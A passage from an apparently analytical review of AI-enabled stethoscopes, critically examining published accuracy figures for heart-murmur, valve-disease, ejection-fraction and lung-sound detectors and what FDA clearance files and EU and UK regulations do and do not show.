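The second term accounts for silent disease among the 16% of people without a murmur whom the software also flags. The formula gives 39% when *a* is about one third. Davidsen and colleagues' GPs in Tromsø heard a murmur in 35.5% of people with significant valve disease, and using that figure for *a* would give 41%. The close match is partly luck, since the Tromsø participants came from the general population and the Eko patients from a hospital. More skilled listeners might not help much. Theriault-Lauzier and colleagues report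 that cardiologists who reviewed recorded heart sounds had about the same low sensitivity as GPs.

Mild disease is the most likely to be silent. For disease graded moderate-to-severe or severe, the software's sensitivity was 88.9% for aortic stenosis, 75.0% for aortic regurgitation, 63.3% for mitral regurgitation and 62.5% for mitral stenosis. All four are far above the overall sensitivity of 39.3%, so milder cases must have lowered it. Some of these groups may have been tiny, since 88.9% is 8 out of 9 and 62.5% is 5 out of 8.

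The 39.3% sensitivity seems to be a share of recordings rather than patients, which probably matters too. Its 95% confidence interval, 37.2% to 41.3%, would require about 2,200 observations, and the interval for specificity would require about 1,100. The total is close to the number of usable recordings (79% of 4,081, or about 3,220) and three times the number of patients. If a patient's murmur is audible at only one of four positions, that patient adds one success and three misses, although a doctor would probably act on the single flag. Counting patients instead would raise the sensitivity and lower the specificity.

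By the same calculation, about two thirds of the recordings came from people with valve disease. Such a high share suggests that mild disease counted as a case.

A murmur detector can look much better or worse depending on which patients it is tested on. *Algorithm for predicting valvular heart disease from heart sounds*, the Tromsø study, compares its results with those of Chorba and colleagues, who tested a detector on people with confirmed moderate-to-severe disease and healthy controls. The two programs detected murmurs about equally well, with AUCs of 0.969 in Tromsø and 0.958 in the earlier study. For at least moderate mitral regurgitation, Chorba and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.865, but in the unselected Tromsø population it was 0.549, barely above chance.

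The software's own errors are easiest to judge in aortic stenosis, because listeners nearly always hear a murmur in people with that condition. The software missed about 11% of the serious cases, and probably few of those lacked an audible murmur. It also rejected 21% of all recordings as too poor to analyse. If rejected recordings were equally common in people with and without disease, counting them as misses would lower sensitivity from 39% to 31%.

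### A good murmur detector in a general population

The Tromsø researchers had expert murmur labels, software results and echocardiograms for the same people, so they could distinguish the software's errors in detecting murmurs from cases where disease caused no murmur. They trained a neural network to predict two GPs' murmur grades from 8,496 ten-second recordings of 2,124 adults aged 40 or over. To measure accuracy, they repeatedly trained the network on seven eighths of the development group and tested it on the remaining eighth.

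The network detected at least mild aortic stenosis with an AUC of 0.979, a sensitivity of 90.9% and a specificity of 94.5%. It missed four of 45 cases, three of them mild, and raised 102 false alarms. By those counts, about 29% of the people it flagged had the disease, although the paper reports 19%. About a fifth of the false alarms were in people whose pressure difference across the valve was above 10 mmHg but below 15 mmHg, the study's cut-off for mild stenosis. These people are at higher risk of developing stenosis later, so an early scan may still be useful to them.

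The network was worse at detecting leaking valves, with an AUC of 0.634 for at least moderate aortic regurgitation and 0.549 for mitral regurgitation. Even for severe mitral regurgitation, the AUC was only 0.578. The network did better on patients who were breathless at rest or when walking calmly on level ground, with AUCs of 0.756 for aortic and 0.711 for mitral regurgitation. It found 18 of the 26 people with symptomatic mitral regurgitation.

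The researchers also screened for all valve disease at once, using three definitions of a case:

| What counts as disease | AUC |
|---|---|
| Any stenosis, or at least moderate regurgitation | 0.60 |
| Any stenosis, or severe regurgitation | 0.73 |
| Any stenosis, or at least moderate regurgitation with symptoms | 0.86 |

All three rows use the same recordings and the same network, so a buyer who sees an AUC of 0.86 for "clinically significant valve disease" needs to know which definition the study used. The definition also affects false alarms. Of the clearer murmurs the GPs heard, 45.8% were innocent if only moderate or worse regurgitation counted as disease, but 26.9% if mild regurgitation counted too.

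Adding simple clinical facts improved the prediction of regurgitation. For mitral regurgitation, age and heart rate raised the AUC from about 0.56 to 0.67, and the murmur grade made no statistically significant contribution to the combined model. For aortic regurgitation, the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.75, and the murmur did contribute.

These results come from one town and one recording set-up, a microphone inside the tube of an ordinary stethoscope. The researchers had too few cases of valve disease to train the network directly on the scans. They suggested a network with enough examples might learn signs of mitral regurgitation that murmur labels leave out.

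### Training on scans instead of murmurs

A Cambridge-led team has since tried this. For *Development and validation of AI-Enhanced auscultation for valvular heart disease screening* (2026), McDonald, Gales and colleagues collected heart sounds and echocardiograms from 1,767 British patients with a median age of 74. They first trained a network to detect murmurs in the PhysioNet collections, then retrained it to predict whether the echocardiogram showed at least mild stenosis or at least moderate regurgitation. They trained a separate model for each of the four chest positions and used the highest of the four scores as the patient's result.

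In principle, labels from echocardiograms let a network learn sounds that listeners miss or that don't fit the textbook description of a murmur. They also avoid disagreements between listeners. But they can't help if the disease makes no detectable sound.

In the 263 patients set aside for testing, the AUC was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.88), with a sensitivity of 72% (65% to 79%) and a specificity of 82% (74% to 89%). The team included every recording regardless of quality, which makes the test harder than Eko's. It chose a threshold afterwards that might suit a screening device, so the sensitivity and specificity may be slightly optimistic.

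The test set was small, so McDonald and colleagues also report cross-validated results from the larger training set. The numbers of patients are in brackets:

| Valve disease on the scan | Sensitivity, test set | Sensitivity, training set |
|---|---|---|
| Aortic stenosis, severe | 98% (41) | 98% (132) |
| Aortic stenosis, moderate | 89% (19) | 85% (72) |
| Aortic stenosis, mild | 80% (10) | 67% (51) |
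| Mitral regurgitation, severe | 94% (17) | 90% (58) |
| Mitral regurgitation, moderate | 75% (36) | 50% (176) |
| The same, with no other significant valve disease | 65% (17) | 41% (85) |
| Aortic regurgitation, severe | 45% (11) | 67% (18) |
| Aortic regurgitation, moderate | 58% (26) | 63% (131) |
| The same, with no other significant valve disease | 12% (8) | 40% (35) |
| Tricuspid regurgitation, severe | 83% (18) | 61% (67) |

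The network found nearly all severe aortic stenosis and most severe mitral regurgitation. It was much weaker on moderate regurgitation, especially when this was the patient's only valve fault. It detected 40% of these isolated cases but also flagged 18% of people without significant disease, so it picked up only a little information from the sound.

McDonald and colleagues argue that their network is more accurate than murmur detectors, but the evidence for mitral regurgitation is mixed. In the studies they cite, murmur detectors found 56% to 66% of cases, at varying severity cut-offs. The new network found 84% of moderate or severe cases in the test set. In the training set, the combined figure for moderate and severe cases is about 60%, which is no improvement. The test set had more hospital patients, whose disease is often easier to detect. To find out whether scan labels help, researchers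 would have to train the same network twice on the same patients, once with scan labels and once with murmur labels, and test both versions against the scans.

The recruitment raises another doubt. Hospitals supplied 87% of the patients with significant disease but only 32% of those without, because the team deliberately recruited from places such as valve clinics. Calling every hospital patient diseased and every other patient disease-free would have given a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 68% in the full dataset. A network could therefore have improved its accuracy by recognising hospital background noise, or the stethoscope if the two recruitment groups used different ones. The team adjusted the recordings to reduce differences between stethoscopes. Recruitment setting was also a weaker predictor of disease in the test set, where probably only about one patient in five came from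 primary care. Sensitivity rose steeply with the severity of aortic stenosis and mitral regurgitation, which suggests that the network did learn to detect disease. Results for hospital patients alone would show how much the setting contributed.

A related problem is that the people making the recordings could know the patient's clinical results. A nurse who knew that a patient had severe stenosis might have placed the stethoscope more carefully.

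The mix of patients also limits how far the results apply to screening. Judging from the confidence intervals, about 60% of the test patients had significant disease, so roughly 86% of the people the network flagged had it. An earlier British survey found significant valve disease in 11.3% of people aged 65 or over. At that prevalence, only about a third of flagged people would have it. McDonald and colleagues acknowledge that screening would also turn up more mild and moderate disease, which would lower the sensitivity.

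### Comparison with general practitioners

The team also asked 14 British GPs to judge the test recordings. Their combined sensitivity was 62% and their specificity 64%, both significantly lower than the network's. Taking sensitivity and specificity together, the network did better than 13 of the 14 GPs on the same patients and equalled the other. The GPs also disagreed with each other, and two who judged the same 26 patients agreed on only 17.

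However, the GPs worked under unusual conditions. They listened through headphones, knew only the patient's sex, and could not examine the patient, move the stethoscope or ask about breathlessness. An electronic stethoscope also sounds different from an ordinary one.

The GPs who listened through headphones did not do obviously worse than GPs at the bedside, who had a sensitivity of 44% and a specificity of 69% in the earlier English study. But the patients in the English study had no symptoms, while many in the Cambridge study had severe disease, so the two groups of GPs did not face the same task. The Cambridge study supports using the network to interpret recordings, but it provides less evidence about whether a GP who examines the patient would miss the same cases.

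### How many positions, and the narrower target of aortic stenosis

Recording at four positions takes time, so McDonald and colleagues tested which ones the network needed. At 82% specificity, the tricuspid position alone (the lower left edge of the breastbone) gave a sensitivity of 75% for significant aortic stenosis and 64% for mitral regurgitation. All four positions gave 93% and 84%. Leaving out the pulmonary position made little difference. In Tromsø, by contrast, the pulmonary position was the best single position for aortic stenosis, although its lead over the aortic position could easily be due to chance.

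A Japanese tool checks only for aortic stenosis, using eight seconds of heart sound and a single-lead ECG recorded at just one position, the lower left edge of the breastbone. Saito, Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model Using Phonocardiogram and Single‐Lead ECG*, tested it on 951 patients at three hospitals, 70 of whom had at least moderate stenosis. The AUC was 0.963, the sensitivity 92.9% (86.4% to 98.4%) and the specificity 87.9% (85.5% to 90.0%).

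This study avoided two weaknesses of the Cambridge one. The researchers fixed the model and the threshold before they analysed the test patients, and they tried to enrol everyone who came for a routine scan instead of seeking out people with valve disease. But they accepted scans done up to six months before or after the recording, and they relied on each hospital's routine scan report without a central review. At least one author is affiliated with AMI, the company that makes the device.

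Kothamasu, Sultana and Turaka (2026), in a letter with the same title, object that every patient was already booked for an echocardiogram, while the tool is meant to help doctors decide whether to order one. Even in this group, only 37.8% of flagged patients had the disease. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools for the Screening of Structural and Valvular Heart* reports that 3.1% of Americans aged 65 to 85 have at least moderate aortic stenosis. At that rate, and with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 20% of flagged people would have it. That may be acceptable for a serious disease with an effective treatment, but the tool's accuracy could also change in people whom no one has considered referring.

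The same review lists another commercial stethoscope, Sanolla's VoqX, with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 92% for aortic stenosis. Tools that detect several valve faults generally perform less well. *Automatic Diagnosis of Left Valvular Heart Disease Based on Artificial Intelligence Stethoscope* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents one for stenosis and regurgitation of the aortic and mitral valves. According to *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Precision Cardiovascular Medicine*, the tool's AUC was about 0.85 in the 304 patients used for training and 0.76 in the 210 used for testing. In the test group, its sensitivity was about 70% and its specificity about 74%.

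### Thirteen cases in US primary care

Most of these patients were already in hospital care or had agreed to take part in a population survey. Rancier, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled Digital Stethoscope Improves Point-of-Care Screening*, tested Eko's software in primary care, where it would be most useful. They recruited 357 people aged 50 or over who had heart disease or were at risk of it. Hodson (2026), in *Improving Heart Valve Disease Detection*, adds that none had a previous diagnosis of valve disease or a history of murmur. Primary care clinicians examined them with ordinary stethoscopes, and study coordinators then recorded their heart sounds for the software.

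| | Software | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92.3% | 46.2% |
| Specificity | 86.9% | 95.6% |
| Cases found, of 13 | 12 | 6 |
| False alarms implied by the specificity | 45 | 15 |

The claim that the software doubles the detection rate is based on 13 people. The 95% confidence interval is about 67% to 99% for 12 out of 13, and about 23% to 71% for 6 out of 13. The software's true sensitivity could therefore be excellent or low enough to miss one case in three.

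The evidence for this difference is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.01 suggests. Rancier and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which treats the software and the clinicians as if they had examined separate groups of patients, and their counts give a p-value of about 0.03 on that test. A paired test is more suitable because it considers only the patients on whom the two disagreed. If the software found all six of the clinicians' cases, it was right on all six patients where they disagreed, and p is again 0.03. If the one case that the software missed was among the clinicians' six, the software was right on seven patients and the clinicians on one, and p is 0.07. The software probably did find more cases, but whether the result is statistically significant could depend on one patient.

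A case needed an audible murmur as well as valve disease on the scan, so both sensitivities are for *audible* valve disease. The 13 cases made up 3.6% of the participants, whose median age was 70. In Tromsø, where people were younger on average, scans showed at least moderate mitral regurgitation alone in 13.7%. Grading may differ between the studies, but the gap suggests that defining cases by scan alone would have resulted in many more cases and a much lower sensitivity for the software.

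The comparison also combined the effect of the software with that of the person holding the stethoscope. Coordinators whose job was to make a good recording may have taken more care than clinicians during an appointment. The paper calls the software arm "AI-augmented", but no clinician used the software's result to reach a decision. Clinicians would dismiss some correct flags and some false ones.

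The European Society of Cardiology (2026), whose journal published the study, described the nine-percentage-point drop in specificity as minor, but the share of healthy people wrongly flagged tripled, from 4.4% to 13.1%. The software found six more cases than the clinicians did but also raised about 30 more false alarms. Most people would probably accept that trade-off for moderate or severe valve disease if scans are easy to get.

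Eko has a direct interest in the result. The senior author, Rosalie McDonough, is the company's director of medical affairs, and at least three other authors have been Eko employees with shares in the company. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic are now testing the structural-murmur output of Eko's software. Their results will be most useful if they report silent valve disease separately and still count it when calculating sensitivity.

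### Reduced ejection fraction and the electrocardiogram

A weak left ventricle often produces no murmur, so tools for detecting it usually use an ECG as well as sound. Guo, Pressman and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Reduced Ejection Fraction Using an ECG-Enabled Digital Stethoscope*, tested Eko's tool on 2,960 adults in four US health networks. Each had a single 15-second recording and an echocardiogram within a week. On the echocardiogram, 210 had an ejection fraction of 40% or less.

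The AUC was 0.85, the sensitivity 77.5% (70.7% to 83.4%) and the specificity 78.3% (76.7% to 79.9%). About one in five flagged people had a low ejection fraction. Among unflagged people, 98% did not have a low ejection fraction, but that is only about five percentage points higher than among all participants, 93% of whom had an ejection fraction above 40%.

These results leave out people whose ECG was too poor to analyse. The published percentages imply that the tool gave a result for 178 of the 210 people with a low ejection fraction and correctly flagged 138 of them. It gave no result for 15% of people with a low ejection fraction, compared with 9% of the others. If a missing result counts as a miss, the sensitivity is 138 / 210, or 66%.

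The tool averages the scores of three networks, one for the ECG, one for the sound and one for both together. The developers trained the ECG network on nearly 45,000 ECGs paired with scans, then used 18,999 paired sound and ECG recordings from 1,852 people to refine it and train the other two. If the sound quality is poor, the tool uses the ECG network alone.

Heart sounds carry some information about a weak ventricle. In an earlier study that Guo and colleagues cite, a network using only sound had an AUC of 0.778, compared with 0.804 for one using only a single-lead ECG. Guo and colleagues report that combining the two worked better than the ECG alone, but they do not quantify the gain in the text. An earlier version of the tool that analysed only the ECG also had an AUC of 0.85, in other patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection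 of Heart Diseases* pooled five studies of ECG software with 101,875 patients and found a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 79% without heart sounds. Most ECG software uses 12 leads, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that sound adds little to a good ECG.

The false alarms also suggest that the ECG influences the result. Nearly half of the people wrongly flagged had a widened QRS complex (the part of the ECG produced when the ventricles contract), compared with 13% of those correctly left unflagged. Specificity was only 28% in people with left bundle branch block, a conduction fault that widens this complex, and 41% in people with pacemakers. About a quarter of the false alarms were in people with an ejection fraction of 41% to 49%, just above the cut-off, and some of them may need follow-up anyway. Two readers who independently measured 194 of the scans did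 not always agree on how to classify the ejection fraction (kappa 0.71).

The study by Guo and colleagues doesn't show how well the tool detects unsuspected disease, although they present it as a way to find weak hearts before they cause symptoms. Of the participants, 42% were having their scan because of breathlessness, and over half of the participants with a low ejection fraction already had a diagnosis of heart muscle disease. Nine authors worked for Eko and held shares in it. They developed the algorithm, collated the data analysis and helped write the paper.

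### The tool that beat cardiologists

*AI Stethoscope Detects Heart Failure Better Than Cardiologists* (Yesil, October 2026) reports on a *NEJM AI* study of another tool that combines heart sounds with a single-lead ECG. The tool correctly classified ejection fraction in 82% of 100 patients, compared with 62% for a consensus of cardiologists.

Cardiologists normally diagnose a weak ventricle with an echocardiogram, not by listening to the chest, so the tool outperformed them at a task they seldom have to rely on. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because only 7.6% of the 964 people in the study's separate validation group had a reduced ejection fraction. The tool classified 75.1% of the group correctly, but labeling everyone normal would have been correct for 92.4%.

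The results from the validation group are more informative than the comparison with cardiologists. The AUC was 0.904 (0.876 to 0.930), sensitivity was 86.3% and specificity was 74.2%. Recording at two positions worked as well as recording at four, with an AUC of 0.903. Yesil reports that the tool did better than ECG-only tools and models that included a blood test for heart failure, some evidence that the sound adds useful information. As in the Eko study, all the patients already had a reason for an echocardiogram, and about one in five of those the tool flagged would have had a reduced ejection fraction.

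### Children and other stethoscopes

These studies provide very little evidence about children. The Cambridge study enrolled people over 16, the Eko ejection fraction study and the Japanese one enrolled those aged 18 or over, and the others whose age limits are clear started at 40 or 50. Adults mostly develop valve disease through wear and calcium deposits. Children more often have defects present at birth or, in some countries, damage from rheumatic fever, and McDonald and colleagues warn that these conditions sound different. A tool for children therefore needs its own test, with scans for both healthy children and those with heart defects. The StethAid recordings are not enough for this because all of them contain a murmur.

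The effect of changing the stethoscope is just as uncertain. McDonald and colleagues used the Littmann 3200 and the Eko DUO, and see this as reason to be confident that their network will work on existing devices. But their overall result combines the two, so good results on one could hide poor results on the other. Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues used two Eko models, while the Japanese and Tromsø teams each used a single recording system. To measure the effect of the device, researchers would need to record the same hearts with two stethoscopes in turn, as the Melbourne team did for children's lungs. Until a manufacturer does this, a hospital should treat the published accuracy as applying only to the stethoscope used in the study.

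## What regulators' clearance files show

A company that wants to sell a wheeze or murmur detector in the United States needs FDA clearance. The FDA publishes its clearance letter and a summary of the evidence. These files usually show how many cases a tool missed, which stethoscopes it works with and which patients it is for. But the company writes the summary, and the accuracy figures come from its own tests.

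### Substantial equivalence

The tools discussed here reached the US market by the 510(k) route, named after a section of medical device law. The company argues that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a similar one already on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that its product is as safe and effective as the predicate.

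In 2023, Tyto Care, an Israeli telehealth company, replaced a wheeze detector based on fixed rules with a neural network. Tyto had to supply accuracy data because the algorithm was new, according to the copy of the clearance file published by Innolitics. It did not have to show that patients fared better, or get an outside group to repeat the test.

Clearance does not require a fixed minimum accuracy. In Innolitics' *Eko Murmur Analysis Software (EMAS)*, a copy of Eko's 2022 murmur file, Eko compares its results with the lower ends of the confidence intervals for the predicate, a product called eMurmur. Those were 72.9% for sensitivity and 74.9% for specificity, and Eko's own lower bounds were well above them, at 82.6% and 81.3%. A later eMurmur product has the same two lower bounds, with estimates of 85.0% and 86.7%, and these intervals are consistent with a test on only 60 cases with a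 pathological murmur and 60 without. A larger test with the same estimates would have had narrower intervals, so Eko would have had to exceed higher lower bounds.

Two products of the same type can also face different standards. Anumana's tool for detecting a low ejection fraction from an ECG had to exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, and it reached 84.5% and 83.6%, according to Innolitics' *Low Ejection Fraction AI-ECG Algorithm*. Six months later, the FDA cleared Eko's ELEFT in the same product category with a sensitivity of 74.7% and a specificity of 77.5% (Barbella, 2024). Even the upper ends of Eko's confidence intervals are below the 80% that Anumana's tool had to exceed. The companies tested different patients, so this doesn't prove that Anumana's tool is better.

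### Tyto's wheeze detector

The FDA (2026) cleared the newest version of Tyto's wheeze detector on 2 June 2026. It analyses recordings from one device, the Tyto Stethoscope, in people aged two or over. Families can use it at home without a prescription but need a health professional to interpret the result. The software doesn't process recordings shorter than six seconds. It reports that a wheeze is suspected, that none is suspected, or that it could not analyse the recording. The summary doesn't include how often the third result occurs.

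In the file for Tyto's 2026 clearance, the AUC is 0.96, the sensitivity 55% (95% confidence interval 43% to 65%) and the specificity 99%. These figures come from a 2023 test of the predicate, the December 2023 version of the same product, because Tyto did not test the new version's accuracy. The company applied again mainly to get permission for future updates. The only other change was to replace outside software components that had known security flaws, and Tyto judged that this did not affect accuracy.

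For that test, Tyto used 371 recordings from 359 people who had used the stethoscope in real life. Three lung specialists listened to each recording and decided by majority whether it contained a wheeze. They identified wheezes in 86 recordings. The published percentages imply that the software found 47 of these, missed 39, and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 285.

Recordings from real users make a more realistic test than recordings made for a study. However, only about 27 of the test recordings came from people known to have asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, who are among the most likely to need a wheeze detector. Adults supplied just 23 of the 86 wheezes, so the sensitivity in adults is very uncertain. Eko's 2022 murmur file states that no test patients were in the training data. Tyto's 2023 summary does not say this, although its training recordings also came from real-world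 use.

### An AUC of 0.96 and a sensitivity of 55%

The sensitivity is low despite the high AUC because Tyto set a strict threshold. The older, rule-based tool had a lower AUC of 0.91 but found more wheezes. The older tool's AUC and confidence interval are the same in its own clearance file, also copied by Innolitics, as in the 2023 comparison, so Tyto probably used the same recordings for both tests. The first two count rows below assume that it did, and the last three assume that 5% of recordings contain a wheeze.

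| | Older rule-based tool | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 69% | 55% |
| Specificity | 92% | 99% |
| Wheezes found in the test, of 86 | about 59 | 47 |
| False alarms in the test, of 285 | about 23 | 3 |
| Wheezes found per 1,000 recordings, of 50 | 34 | 27 |
| False alarms per 1,000 recordings, of 950 | 76 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 31% | 73% |

A strict threshold makes sense if wheezes are rare and families use the tool often, because most of the older tool's alarms would then be false. But Tyto could have chosen a looser one. If the scores followed the two bell curves described earlier, an AUC of 0.965 would allow a sensitivity of about 88% at the older tool's specificity. This estimate is rough, since the same model predicts a sensitivity of 60% at the threshold Tyto chose, slightly more than the 55% Tyto measured.

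The choice of threshold did not affect whether the new tool passed its main test. Tyto had to show that the new tool's AUC was no more than 0.05 below the older tool's, allowing for chance. It was 0.057 higher (0.029 to 0.092), so the new tool passed even though it found fewer wheezes.

The AUC is based on a score that users never see. For a yes-or-no answer, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which for this tool is (0.55 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.77.

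A negative result cannot rule out a wheeze, because the software missed 45% of wheezes. Tyto reports a negative predictive value of 97%, but its predictive values imply that only about 5% of recordings contain a wheeze, so labelling every recording wheeze-free would be correct about 95% of the time. The negative likelihood ratio is about 0.45 / 0.99 = 0.45. For a breathless child with asthma who has a 50% chance of wheezing, a negative result would lower that chance only to about 31%.

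A positive result is much more informative. Its likelihood ratio is about 52, though this rests on only three false alarms.

### Crackles, rhonchi and the comparison with doctors

The FDA later cleared two more Tyto detectors, one for crackles in July 2024 (FDA, 2024) and one for rhonchi in April 2025. Both files compare the software with doctors who were not lung specialists. The doctors listened to each recording and rated how likely it was to contain the sound, and Tyto calculated AUCs from their ratings and from the software's scores. The reference standard was again the majority view of three lung specialists.

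| | Crackles | Rhonchi |
|---|---|---|
| Software's AUC, from its score | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Doctors' AUC, from their ratings | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Software's sensitivity | 72% | 60% |
| Software's specificity | 99% | 99% |
| AUC of the software's yes-or-no answer | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The last row is calculated here from the sensitivity and specificity. On this measure, the software's lead over the doctors shrinks by more than half for crackles and nearly disappears for rhonchi. The comparison slightly favors the doctors, because their figures still use their full range of ratings. Tyto's summaries don't report the doctors' sensitivity at the software's specificity, so they don't show whether the doctors would have missed more crackles than the software does.

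The software also had an advantage in training. Tyto's database contains 1.8 million lung sound recordings, and Healio (2025) reports that the company trained its software on recordings in which lung specialists had identified the abnormal sounds. The test therefore favored the software because it rewarded identifying sounds as lung specialists do, and the doctors in the comparison had different training.

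Tyto also reports perfect repeatability for the software (kappa 1.0), compared with 0.42 for the doctors on crackles and 0.57 on rhonchi. The software always gives the same answer to the same sound file, which is why the rhonchi summary calls its repeatability "by design". A parent who records the same child twice will produce two different files, and Tyto did not test whether the answers would match.

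The FDA cleared the rhonchi detector for prescription use only. Tyto has not established the detector's accuracy in people with obesity, and the summaries for the wheeze and crackle detectors don't mention weight. Tyto used a reference device from 2010, the VRIxp, to support the claim that software can detect crackles, but its comparison table lists the device's performance as "Unknown".

### Eko's files

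The next table compares the main clearance files. ELEFT's accuracy figures come from the company and are consistent with the confidence intervals in its file.

| Product and clearance | Test set | Reference standard | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) | Limits of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyto wheeze, 2026 | 371 recordings, 86 with wheeze (2023 test) | Majority of three lung specialists | 55% (43% to 65%) | 99% (97% to 100%) | Tyto Stethoscope, age 2 and over, no prescription needed |
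| Tyto crackles, 2024 | 446 recordings, 120 with crackles | Majority of three lung specialists | 72% (63% to 79%) | 99% (97% to 100%) | Same as for wheeze |
| Tyto rhonchi, 2025 | 400 recordings, 100 with rhonchi | Majority of three lung specialists | 60% (50% to 69%) | 99% (97% to 100%) | Tyto Stethoscope, age 2 and over, prescription only, accuracy not established in obesity |
| Eko murmurs (EMAS), 2022 | 2,380 recordings, 615 people | Cardiologists' labels plus echocardiogram | 85.6% (82.6% to 88.7%) | 84.4% (81.3% to 87.5%) | Children and adults, prescription only |
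| Eko murmurs (EFAST), 2025 | 2,460 recordings, 615 people, 259 disputed recordings excluded | Cardiologists' labels plus echocardiogram | 83.4% (80.2% to 86.6%) | 86.0% (82.2% to 89.8%) | Children and adults, prescription only |
| Eko low ejection fraction (ELEFT), 2024 | 3,456 recordings, 307 excluded for poor ECG | Echocardiogram | 74.7% (69.4% to 79.6%) | 77.5% (75.9% to 79.0%) | People at risk of heart failure, needs an ECG |
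| Eko CORE 300 stethoscope, 2026 | No clinical accuracy test | None | None | None | Amplifies sound and calculates heart rate |

The 2026 wheeze file gives a specificity interval of 99% to 100%, but the crackle file gives 97% to 100% for the same test. The wider interval fits three errors in 285 recordings.

The overall figures for EFAST combine very different results for children and adults. According to the FDA file, specificity was 94% in adults but only 76% (69% to 83%) in children, probably because the software mistook innocent murmurs for structural ones. A children's clinic can therefore expect about one false alarm for every four recordings without a structural murmur.

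EFAST also grades its positive results as "high likelihood" or "moderate likelihood". Assuming that 25% of patients have structural heart disease, Eko calculates that 65% of high-likelihood results in children would be correct, but only 23% of moderate-likelihood ones. A moderate-likelihood result would therefore barely change a child's chance of having the disease. If only 5% of the children had it, about 23% of high-likelihood results would be correct.

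The newest Eko file shows why buyers need to check what the FDA cleared. *Eko Health Launches CORE 300* (Pennic, 2026) describes the CORE 300 as an FDA-cleared AI stethoscope with structural murmur detection. But the FDA clearance it links to covers only amplifying, filtering and transmitting body sounds and calculating heart rate. To support that clearance, Eko provided laboratory tests but no clinical accuracy data.

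Murmur detection on the CORE 300 would need a separate clearance, such as the one for EFAST. Eko tested EFAST on two older stethoscopes, the CORE and the CORE 500. The CORE 300 picks up the same frequencies as those two, 20 to 2,000 hertz, but that alone doesn't show that EFAST would work equally well on it. The CORE 300 also has no ECG, which ELEFT needs as input.

Announcements can also overstate what the FDA cleared. The 2022 Cardiac Interventions Today headline *FDA Clears Eko’s Murmur Analysis Software for Detecting Valvular Heart Disease* goes beyond the FDA's wording, which covers detecting and classifying murmurs and states that the results are not diagnoses. The difference matters because the software later found only 39% of valve disease in an outside evaluation.

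### Updating a model without a new clearance

A company normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan removes this requirement for specific changes the FDA has agreed to in advance. All three Tyto products now have such a plan, which allows Tyto to retrain the model on more data, adjust how the software processes sound, and add other stethoscopes that the FDA has cleared for use without a prescription.

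Before releasing an update, Tyto must test it on stored recordings that represent the intended patients. For the crackle detector, the lower bound of the confidence interval must be above 62.79% for sensitivity and 96.68% for specificity, which are roughly the lower bounds from the original test. For the wheeze detector, both lower bounds must be at least as high as those of the most recent version.

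These rules would block a large loss of accuracy but could allow a moderate one, because a bigger test narrows the confidence interval, which raises its lower bound. The original crackle test had 120 recordings with crackles, a sensitivity of 72% and a lower bound of 63%. A new model with a sensitivity of 66%, tested on 1,000 recordings with crackles, would also have a lower bound of 63% and would pass. Likewise, a wheeze detector with a sensitivity of 47% could replace the current one. The crackle plan specifies how Tyto must determine the sample size, but the public summary doesn't give the number.

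One advantage of the wheeze plan over the crackle plan is that each version must match the lower bounds of the previous one, so a series of updates cannot gradually lower them. Under the crackle plan, the pass mark stays at the original level, so an update could undo an earlier improvement and still pass.

The crackle plan is stricter about new stethoscopes than the wheeze plan. For crackles, Tyto must meet the sensitivity and specificity targets separately on the new stethoscope and the old one. For wheezes, the targets appear to apply to all recordings together. Tyto will also report wheeze results for each stethoscope, but the plan sets no pass mark for them, so good results on the old stethoscope could compensate for poor results on the new one.

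For crackles, Tyto must also tell users about a change and update the label with the new accuracy, but the wheeze summary includes no such promise. A buyer could overlook the wheeze plan because the product's entry in FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists no authorised plan, although the FDA wrote in its letter that it had reviewed and cleared one.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

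Eko plans to sell the CORE 300 in the UK and some EU countries, where an FDA clearance has no legal force. The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The software is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A wheeze detector would probably be in class IIa, but the class of a heart failure tool would depend on its exact purpose.

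In the EU, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess products in class IIa or higher. The manufacturer must also carry out a clinical evaluation. Under EU guidance, the evaluation of software should show that the output is linked to the condition, that the software processes its input correctly, and that it performs well in the intended patients. The manufacturer must keep collecting evidence after the product goes on sale, but it doesn't have to run a randomised trial. The EU requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so a European hospital may have to ask the manufacturer for figures that the FDA publishes.

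The EU's AI Act treats AI medical devices that need a notified body as high-risk, so manufacturers must also manage risks, control data quality, keep logs, and provide for human oversight. Hospitals must follow the instructions and monitor how the tool performs. The Act as passed in 2024 applied these rules to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028, so buyers should check which date is in force.

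Great Britain's own regulations, which derive from older EU directives, allow some diagnostic software into class I, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. Great Britain also accepts many products with the EU's CE mark under transitional rules, and Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on whether technologies are worth their cost, assesses products separately, so a tool can be sold in the UK without NICE having recommended it.

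### Fast clearance and later evidence

The case for clearing these tools on accuracy data alone is that they pose little direct physical risk and a clinician can listen to the recording behind any result. A trial can take years, and the company may replace the model before it ends. Devices already sold also supply evidence, since all three Tyto test sets came from stethoscopes in use. A similar argument supports change control plans, because a company that must seek clearance for every improvement may leave a worse model on the market. The FDA took 267 days to decide on the 2026 wheeze application, which contained no new accuracy data.

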